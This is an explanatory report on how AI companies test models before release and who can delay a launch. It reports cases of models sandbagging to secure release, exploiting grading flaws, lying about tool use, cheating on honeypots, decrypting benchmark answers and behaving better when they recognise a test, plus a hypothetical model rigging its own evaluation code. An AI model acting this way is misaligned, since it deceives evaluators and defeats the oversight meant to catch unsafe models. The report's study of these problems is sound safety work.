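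Suppose people have checked every flag and found no real failures. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% only if *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

Even 3,000 clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, that could mean 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean trials. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8*n), where n is the number of trials, and 3,000 apparently clean trials are consistent with 12,500 failures a day.

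The trials also have to be independent. Bloom can write ten scenarios and four variations of each, for 50 conversations in total. A model that handles one scenario well will probably handle its variations well too. If the 50 conversations provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the bound on the failure rate rises from about 6% to about 26%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Petri's scenarios encourage models to misbehave, so a model that fails in 5% of them won't necessarily fail in 5% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a behaviour. To estimate how often a model will fail after release, a company needs trials that resemble real use.

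### Forecasting behaviour from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to get such trials. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Judge models then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of bad replies was the forecast for the new model. After release, the same judges checked a sample of its real conversations so the researchers could see how accurate the forecast had been.

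The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, outside developers and conversations with attached files. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but finalized them before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

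The correlation between the forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some of the behaviours are nearly a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that distinguished the common ones from the rare ones would do well on this measure.

The simulation was more useful for judging whether a behaviour became more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the categories that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

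However, the researchers also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with a simple guess that each rate would stay the same as it was for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than this guess in only 11 of the 20 categories and no better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company mostly needs forecasts for the rates that change, though it can't know in advance which ones will.

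The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
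| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three. The main cause seems to have been that the simulation did not match the real product closely enough. After separating the sources of error, the researchers estimated that a perfect copy of the product's environment would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main difference.

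The environment is harder to reproduce when testing agents, because they edit files and use other software. OpenAI can't give an untested model free access to the real systems, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, another model could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones. This is encouraging, but it only shows that the sessions look real. Forecasting how often an agent will do damage is harder.

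Outside testers can use a less accurate version of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are still useful to a tester who has three days with a model and no access to the company's records.

Checking the forecasts took time too. The researchers first looked at the GPT-5.4 results on 21 April 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The conversations they needed dated from 12 to 26 March, so a company that ran this check routinely could have had the results several weeks earlier.

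### Where automation beats people

Automation has the clearest advantage in comparing each new model with the last. OpenAI uses automated tests to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, its document on how they should behave. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The last two figures may differ only by chance. Reliably detecting a real drop of two percentage points would take about 4,000 independent prompts per model. Software can run and score that many overnight, while a person would need months.

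Comparisons are also less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge is a little too strict with both models, the difference between their scores will still be roughly right. The comparison doesn't work if the new model's style misleads the judge more often, or if the scoring rules have changed. Meridian Labs therefore advises users to rerun the older model whenever they change the rules.

Averaging repeated runs removes much of the random variation in test scores. Gautam and colleagues ran the same eight scenarios ten times on each model. For models with their normal safety training, a single run typically differed from the ten-run result by 8.3 points out of 100, while an average of nine runs was within 0.9 points. People rarely have time to repeat a test nine times, and they would get bored and remember their earlier answers.

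The other big advantage is breadth. Two auditors each play 181 scenarios, which gives Anthropic 362 transcripts per model, on subjects from drug synthesis to conflicts between professional duty and ethics. A few red teamers with a week would have to skip most of those subjects. They might still find a worse problem in the subject they chose, because they can spend days following up something odd.

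### What it leaves open

Automated evaluation can run a test thousands of times, but the results can still mislead if the test is flawed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, which measures the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The automatic scores for GPT-5.4 implied about 13 hours. When people reviewed the runs, they found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

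A score can also be too low. When the UK AISI gave models ten times the computing budget on a set of hacking tests, they did up to 59% better and were still improving at the highest budget. Testers who ran those tests quickly on a small budget would have underestimated the danger.

The results of behavioural audits depend a good deal on the auditor. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gautam and colleagues estimated the influence on scores at 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving Petri's auditor a real codebase to work with sometimes made it worse at bringing out the behaviour the researchers were looking for. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made Petri's scenarios more realistic, three models got worse scores for concerning behaviour and GPT-5.5 got a better one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused harmful requests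 that the auditor stated openly but went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work. So a company can get different results for the same model by changing the test, and people have to judge which results are closer to real use.

Automated evaluation can also miss unforeseen harms. It does find some surprises, and Williams and colleagues found that their method would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But that behaviour was fairly common, and it is the only new kind they report from these releases. Old conversations can't include requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them. Even a simulation of a million conversations is likely to miss rare disasters.

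Automation helps least with measuring uplift. An auditor model can simulate a beginner who wants to make a weapon, and a judge model can score the advice it receives. But the auditor has a lot of biology knowledge and never has to carry out the instructions in a laboratory, so it can't replace the participants in an uplift trial. The judge's score is also doubtful, since Gupta and colleagues warn that judge models may not be able to determine whether a technical answer is correct.

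## When the model under test recognises or helps run the test

A company short of time can use a new model to help run its own tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, staff had the model debug its own evaluation software, analyse results and fix faults "under time pressure". This makes testing faster, but it gives the model a way to influence its scores. A model can also influence them by recognising a test and behaving differently during it.

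### A model that debugs its own tests

Anthropic worries that a misaligned model, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could tamper with the software that measures it. Suppose an engineer asks the model to stop a hacking test from crashing. The model fixes the crash but also changes the scoring so that some successful attacks count as failures, and the engineer approves the whole change because the launch is next week. Anthropic expects such tampering to get harder to catch. It wrote that while schedules stay compressed, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

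For now, ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger problem than deliberate sabotage. A model can misdiagnose a fault in the test, and its repair can then raise or lower every score.

Anthropic thought the risk of tampering was small because it considered models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

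The lack of evidence is only as reliable as the tests that looked for it, and Opus 4.6 had helped to repair tests and interpret results. Anthropic's passage on the problem doesn't specify which tests. If the model worked only on coding benchmarks, the alignment evidence is unaffected. Some of that evidence also came from Anthropic staff using the model in their own work, from some outside users trying it, and from UK AISI checking whether it would sabotage safety research. UK AISI found no sabotage, and Opus 4.6 presumably hadn't worked on the institute's software.

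The argument from training methods is less circular, because it draws on experience with earlier models that people had already used for months. By then, people would probably have noticed a model that often pursued its own goals, but they might have missed one that did so only in rare situations. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. It went from very low to low in the system card for Mythos 5.1, because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

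Still, a company that banned models from this work would probably leave more errors in its tests. While testing how well Opus 4.6 could do AI research, Anthropic tried out a Claude-based tool that compared results across models. The tool found grading failures and two parts of a task about making code run faster where Opus 4.6 had broken the rules. Staff had found the same rule-breaking in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts themselves.

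Anthropic could get most of the benefit by having an older model do the debugging and a person approve every change to the scoring. This wouldn't rule out tampering, since the older model could have faults too, but the model under test would no longer be changing its own test. Anthropic also uses models to review its conclusions, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can catch contradictions and missing steps, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude models are trustworthy.

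### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sometimes it has an obvious effect on the score. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Doing this takes considerable skill, but it doesn't show how well the model can find information on the web.

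A less visible problem with safety tests is that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The easiest check is to count how often the model mentions being tested, but UK AISI's work on Opus 4.6 suggests this count can be badly misleading.

| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the test in a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
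| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests about a fifth as often as the two older models, but it was better than both at telling tests from real use when UK AISI asked it to do so on pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Counting only these mentions would have suggested that test recognition was becoming less of a problem.

Anthropic therefore also looks inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the company did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines each transcript from the behavioural audit with interpretability tools, which translate parts of the model's internal activity into something readable. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence was weak or that the awareness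 had no connection to anything the model did. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% excludes transcripts in which the model suspected a test but didn't act on it, because those score 5 or less, so the share in which it suspected a test could be higher. The figure also doesn't distinguish better behaviour from worse. Suspecting a test might have led the model to refuse a request it would have accepted from a real customer, or to go along with something harmful because nobody would really get hurt. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

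The figure also depends on the scenarios. If a third of them are obviously artificial, a clever model will recognise that third, which is little evidence of what it would do with a real customer. The figure also can't be compared with every earlier one. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives a rate of about 29%, but that was the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it acted on the thought.

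Companies can't easily train models to stop recognising tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed every training example that showed awareness of being tested. The awareness still rose during training, even though the run was very small. The speaker expects the same in any modern model that learns by trial and error on tasks with a reward.

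### How much difference it makes

There is now little doubt that a model's awareness of being tested can change the results. Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning during Apollo's tests and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning tasks with a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Muse Spark also sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to avoid losing its chance of release.

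The effect varies a lot between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot on which Claude models often cheat and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one very obvious trap, and calls it very tentative.

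peralice also reports results from a larger set of honeypots. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, so the new model looked far more honest. peralice then gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with flaws that a model could exploit, and it cheated. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on recognisable traps. If that's right, a company that tested only with honeypots would have reported a large improvement in honesty that its customers would not see.

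Researchers can also try to turn the awareness down from the inside. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's method had four steps:

1. Give the model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation.
2. Record the model's internal activity for each prompt and subtract one from the other. The difference, *v*, is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test".
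3. Run the safety tests again while subtracting a little of that direction at every layer of the model, so that new activity = old activity − 0.1 × *v*. Here *v* is scaled to the typical strength of the activity in the model's middle layer. Anthropic chose 0.1 because it was about the most the model could take before its outputs became strange.
4. Repeat the tests with meaningless directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, to find out how much any interference changes the results.

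Of the four directions Anthropic tried, the one from the testing-versus-conversation pair had a clear effect. In the behavioural audits, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more often. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful instructions from a business. Deception of users and power-seeking increased less.

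Results on other tests barely changed. Opus 4.6 still almost never blackmailed anyone, framed anyone for a crime or sabotaged research in scenarios designed to elicit such behaviour, and it didn't flatter users more. Its scores on two sets of practical biology questions stayed the same, so Anthropic found no sign that it had been hiding its knowledge on them.

Anthropic concluded that if Opus 4.6 were much less aware of being tested, it would behave only slightly worse than its tests had shown, and still substantially better than the older Opus 4.1. This seems plausible, but the experiment could be wrong in either direction. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic found that suppression had substantially reduced the rate of unexpressed awareness but left it fairly high, so full suppression might have changed the behaviour more. Anthropic also points out that considering whether a request is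 a test may be part of how the model identifies suspicious requests in real use. If so, suppressing that habit would make the model behave worse in the experiment than it would with customers.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, in its outside review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, named evaluation awareness as the main concern with the alignment assessment. METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" on the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals.

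Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes similar experiments on models that anyone can download, and notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there are no real consequences. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in tests and in real use when they came across a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in the tests.

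Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose made a large one, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. A model that takes an access restriction for a puzzle will presumably try to get round it, but the same model may leave it alone when working in a real company.

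This may also explain peralice's result. The added line revealed both that the task was a test and that the test measured behaviour, and Fable 5.2 may have reacted mostly to the second part. If so, companies should worry less about whether a model knows it is in a test and more about whether it can guess what the testers want. A wrong guess may cause a needless delay, but a correct one may lead a company to release a model because of good behaviour that it shows only to testers.

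### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones. This can happen quickly, as it did with Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. With one attempt at each challenge in the subset Anthropic uses, Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% on average, Opus 4.5 solved 79% and Opus 4.6 solved 93%. With 30 attempts at each, Opus 4.6 solved all of them. It was released 129 days after Sonnet 4.5.

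Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations, so they could no longer track progress. This was somewhat too sweeping, because the model solved 66% of CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, on the first attempt, which left room for a better model to score higher. But Anthropic's testers had seen abilities that the benchmarks didn't capture, including some they hadn't expected until later. Anthropic's policy had no formal capability threshold for hacking, so the lack of a good test didn't block the release. The company responded by adding safeguards and planning harder tests.

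On AI research, where Anthropic did have a threshold, "saturated" mostly meant that Opus 4.6 had scored too high for the tests to rule out that it could replace an entry-level researcher. It made a program for training a small language model run 34 times as fast, when the pass mark was 4 times. On a set of small research projects, it scored 0.612 against a pass mark of 0.6, which Opus 4.5 had already passed with 0.604. It failed other tests, including the harder part of a compiler-writing task, where it passed 66% of the checks and needed 90%.

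When a model passes such a limit, the quick test can no longer show that it is safe, though this doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous. That left the survey of 16 staff on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher with three months of work on better tools.

At first, eleven of the 16 respondents said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who disagreed with the majority. Some of their other answers had seemed inconsistent with a yes, such as that the model probably couldn't manage a week-long task even with help. All five turned out to have had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The official result, after this follow-up, was zero out of 16.

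It is reasonable to ask people to clarify a strange answer, but Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who said no, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Questioning all 16 would have been fairer, preferably through someone with no stake in the launch. Anthropic also set no pass mark in advance. It expected a model over the threshold to get many yeses across most kinds of work, and five out of 16 might not have been enough anyway. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but the survey could not have settled a closer case. Anthropic called the argument "more tenuous than for any previous model".

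Outside testers run out of hard tests too. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, though it also misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone, and it relied partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

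Slow tests have held up better. In an uplift trial, people using Opus 4.6 wrote laboratory protocols for a difficult virology task, and experts counted the critical errors. The protocols averaged 6.6 errors, well above Anthropic's limit of 1.8 for ruling out the higher danger level. The same model exceeded the limits on all six automated computational biology tasks in a set. The trial was less useful for comparing models, because participants had three days with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5. Still, its result was clear, which was no longer true of the automated tasks. This is awkward for a company on a tight schedule, because the tests it can run overnight tend to stop being useful first.

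By November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was describing the whole process as a matter of judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher biology threshold, but disputed Anthropic's decision on research automation. He also asked what biology result would have crossed the threshold. A company could answer that before testing starts, and doing so would add almost no delay.

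### Other judges, human readers and real use

A company worried about circular results can start by using a different model as the judge. In Anthropic's main audit of Opus 4.6, the judge was a version of Opus 4.5 without safety training. Opus 4.5 had also written much of the reasoning text used in the early training of Opus 4.6, so the judge may have rated some of the new model's bad habits as normal. Anthropic ran a second audit with Petri, using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Opus 4.6 still ranked at or near the top.

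That is reassuring about bias towards Claude, and such an audit takes only hours. The three judges could still share blind spots, and averaging their scores, as Anthropic did, can hide a disagreement. If two judges give a transcript 1 and the third gives it 10, the average is an unremarkable 4. Having a person read every transcript on which the judges differ widely would be safer. A new judge doesn't help if the model recognised the test, because the transcript itself will be misleading.

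People who read test transcripts catch some things that don't show up in scores. Anthropic once tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made dangerous. Scores alone were not enough to distinguish some of them from merely erratic models, so people had to read the transcripts.

Human reviewers usually check only what a model has flagged. To look for sandbagging, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. A researcher then reviewed the transcripts with suspicious grades and found no explicit sandbagging, but did not read the rest, where Sonnet 4.5 could have overlooked some. Reading 200 of those unflagged transcripts would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. If the readers found no sandbagging, they could be fairly confident that Sonnet 4.5 had missed it in no more than about 1.5% of the unflagged transcripts.

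Even careful reading can't reveal a motive that the model never writes down, so Anthropic also looked for tasks on which later checkpoints did worse than earlier ones, which could happen if the model had learned to hide an ability. Of about 200 tasks, eight showed a drop. Six of these had ordinary explanations, such as refusals. The other two were weapons-related, and Anthropic didn't clearly understand those drops, though a brief investigation suggested they were harmless. The check would miss a model that had hidden an ability from the start, because its scores wouldn't drop. Anthropic admits that subtle sandbagging could easily escape the check.

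Tests built from real use are a better answer to evaluation awareness because they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with new models partly for this reason. When testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its auditor model a small library of real internal transcripts, code and documents to help it write more convincing scenarios.

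Incidents are another source of safety tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks after it misbehaved, then turned the failures into tests. Versions that did better on those tests later behaved more safely in real use. Few safety tests have been confirmed this way. The drawback is that something has to go wrong first, which is acceptable for a coding agent that oversteps its permissions but not for help with a biological weapon.

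Outside testers rarely have real user conversations to work with because, as OpenAI acknowledges, those conversations are private, so the most informative evidence about a model often stays with the company that made it. They mostly have to write artificial scenarios, and Muse Spark's reasoning showed that a model can recognise who wrote them. Independence from the company protects a test from tampering but doesn't make it more realistic.

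Outside replication works best where the result doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. In a week of testing Opus 4.6's hacking skills, CAISI found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. A model could hold back on a test like that, but it can't fake a success, and it can't saturate the test while vulnerabilities remain to be found.

Replication is weaker when the company supplies much of the evidence. As with Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.2 partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic, and partly on its own access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was not certain. It reached that view on 23 September, 47 days before the release, based on an early version of the model.

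Nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated the suppression experiment with the access METR had, which was limited to sending the model requests and reading its replies. The experiment requires reading and changing the model's internal activity. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* could do this because it used models whose internals are public. For a closed model, the company would have to let outsiders run the experiment on its own machines. With the directions already computed, most of the remaining work would be rerunning automated audits, which could fit into even a short testing window.

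## How safety teams and lawyers can hold back a release

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to launch the model. A bad result delays the release only if the people who understand the result can make the company wait.

A safety or legal team with a right to advise can call a release too dangerous, but the decision-maker may go ahead anyway. A team with a right to delay can postpone the launch, for example until testers have repeated an experiment. A team with a veto can stop the launch altogether.

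If a launch needs a committee's approval, it waits until the committee has read the evidence, but if the committee can only block a launch, the launch goes ahead unless the committee spots a problem in time. This difference matters a lot when the last test results arrive only days before the planned date.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Three teams at Anthropic wrote the report on what Opus 4.6 could do. Two covered biology and hacking, and the third, a new team called Takeoff Intel, apparently covers the automation of AI research. The Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report. Anthropic then consulted outside experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a final version, and the stress testers commented again. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the safety policy, made their decision only after these steps.

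The stress testers had a right to advise, which has some value because an executive who ignores written criticism does so knowingly and leaves a record. But the system card doesn't include their criticism, so readers can't tell whether it changed anything.

These steps also have to happen in order, because reviewers need a draft to criticise. If drafting, criticism, consultation, redrafting, further criticism and the decision each took two working days, they would add twelve working days after the last test. Anthropic can save some time by drafting while tests are still running, and it kept gathering evidence throughout the process.

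Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) nineteen days after launching Opus 4.6. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, the main document is now a Risk Report, which covers all of the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.

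The officer's duties include approving release decisions, but the approval rules contain no procedure for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. It is therefore unclear whether the officer can veto a release or only has an unusually strong right to advise.

The board of directors normally receives the Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months and has recently averaged one model every 34 days, so roughly three to five models come out between reports. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy doesn't require the board to approve that analysis. The board will therefore often review models that customers are already using.

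The same executives propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them. Anthropic changes the policy often, and put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The 26 May version revised the capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

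Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it worries about. That could be right, because a model can help a weapons team a lot without replacing its rarest specialists. But the company revised the threshold two weeks before it launched Fable 5, and its models might have crossed the old one. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the change if Anthropic had needed approval from someone with no stake in the launch.

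### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. It has less power over changes to the safety policy, because the board must consult it but can then approve a change the trustees oppose.

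A policy change on 29 April 2026 gave the Trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, the right to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not asked for a review.

Even if it did, the launch wouldn't have to wait. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. This can take up to 37 days, slightly longer than the average gap between models. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would make the reviews much more useful for decisions.

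Anthropic must arrange an outside review without being asked only if the public version of a report leaves out important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically sped up AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this a very high bar.

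The Trust does have something close to a veto in one situation. If a major reason for Anthropic's decision to go ahead is that its model would add little to the dangers competitors' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. However, the executives who want to go ahead are likely to be the first to judge whether that reason is a major one.

Otherwise, the Trust would have to work through the directors it elects. It could replace them with people who would overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but this would be a slow and drastic way to stop one model. OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors responsible left. An independent review found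 that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Still, a board that fires a chief executive over a dangerous model could face the same pressure from staff and investors.

Outsiders can't fully assess the Trust because some of its rules are secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can block important decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded from the share filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders also control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

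Vacancies also affect whether the board can overrule the chief executive. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the share sale, when one of the Trust's four seats was empty. The Trust had elected three directors and shareholders had elected three, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. If the board had split evenly over whether to overrule him on a release, he could apparently have decided the matter himself.

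### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI staff prepare one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision.

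The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, has a much stronger power. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is a clearer power over a single release than any Anthropic's Trust is publicly known to have. But the committee has to act to stop a release, so it depends on hearing about a problem before the launch. Requiring OpenAI to send it the two reports a fixed number of days in advance would help.

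The committee's independence is also open to question, because many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board too. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

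According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. If the Financial Times was right, the Safety Advisory Group could still meet and make recommendations, but it might get worse evidence, or get it later.

Google DeepMind's published rules are vaguer about who decides. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability needs a response plan, which corporate bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council must approve. Required approval is stronger than a right to advise, but the framework doesn't specify which body makes the final decision.

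The table compares the powers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Who | Power over a release | Independent of management? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stress testers | Advise | No |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | No |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Usually informed afterwards; must approve if the case relies heavily on risks from rivals | The Trust is meant to be; the board partly |
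| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | No |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decide | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt | Partly |

None of these bodies has a formal right only to delay a release. Delays usually come from the process, for example when a team hasn't finished its report or an executive asks for another test. An executive determined to launch on a certain date can refuse to wait for either.

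### When a rival releases a dangerous model

A company can also go ahead with a release by lowering its requirements. Under a clause OpenAI added to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area of risk.

To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the competitor has released such a model, conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

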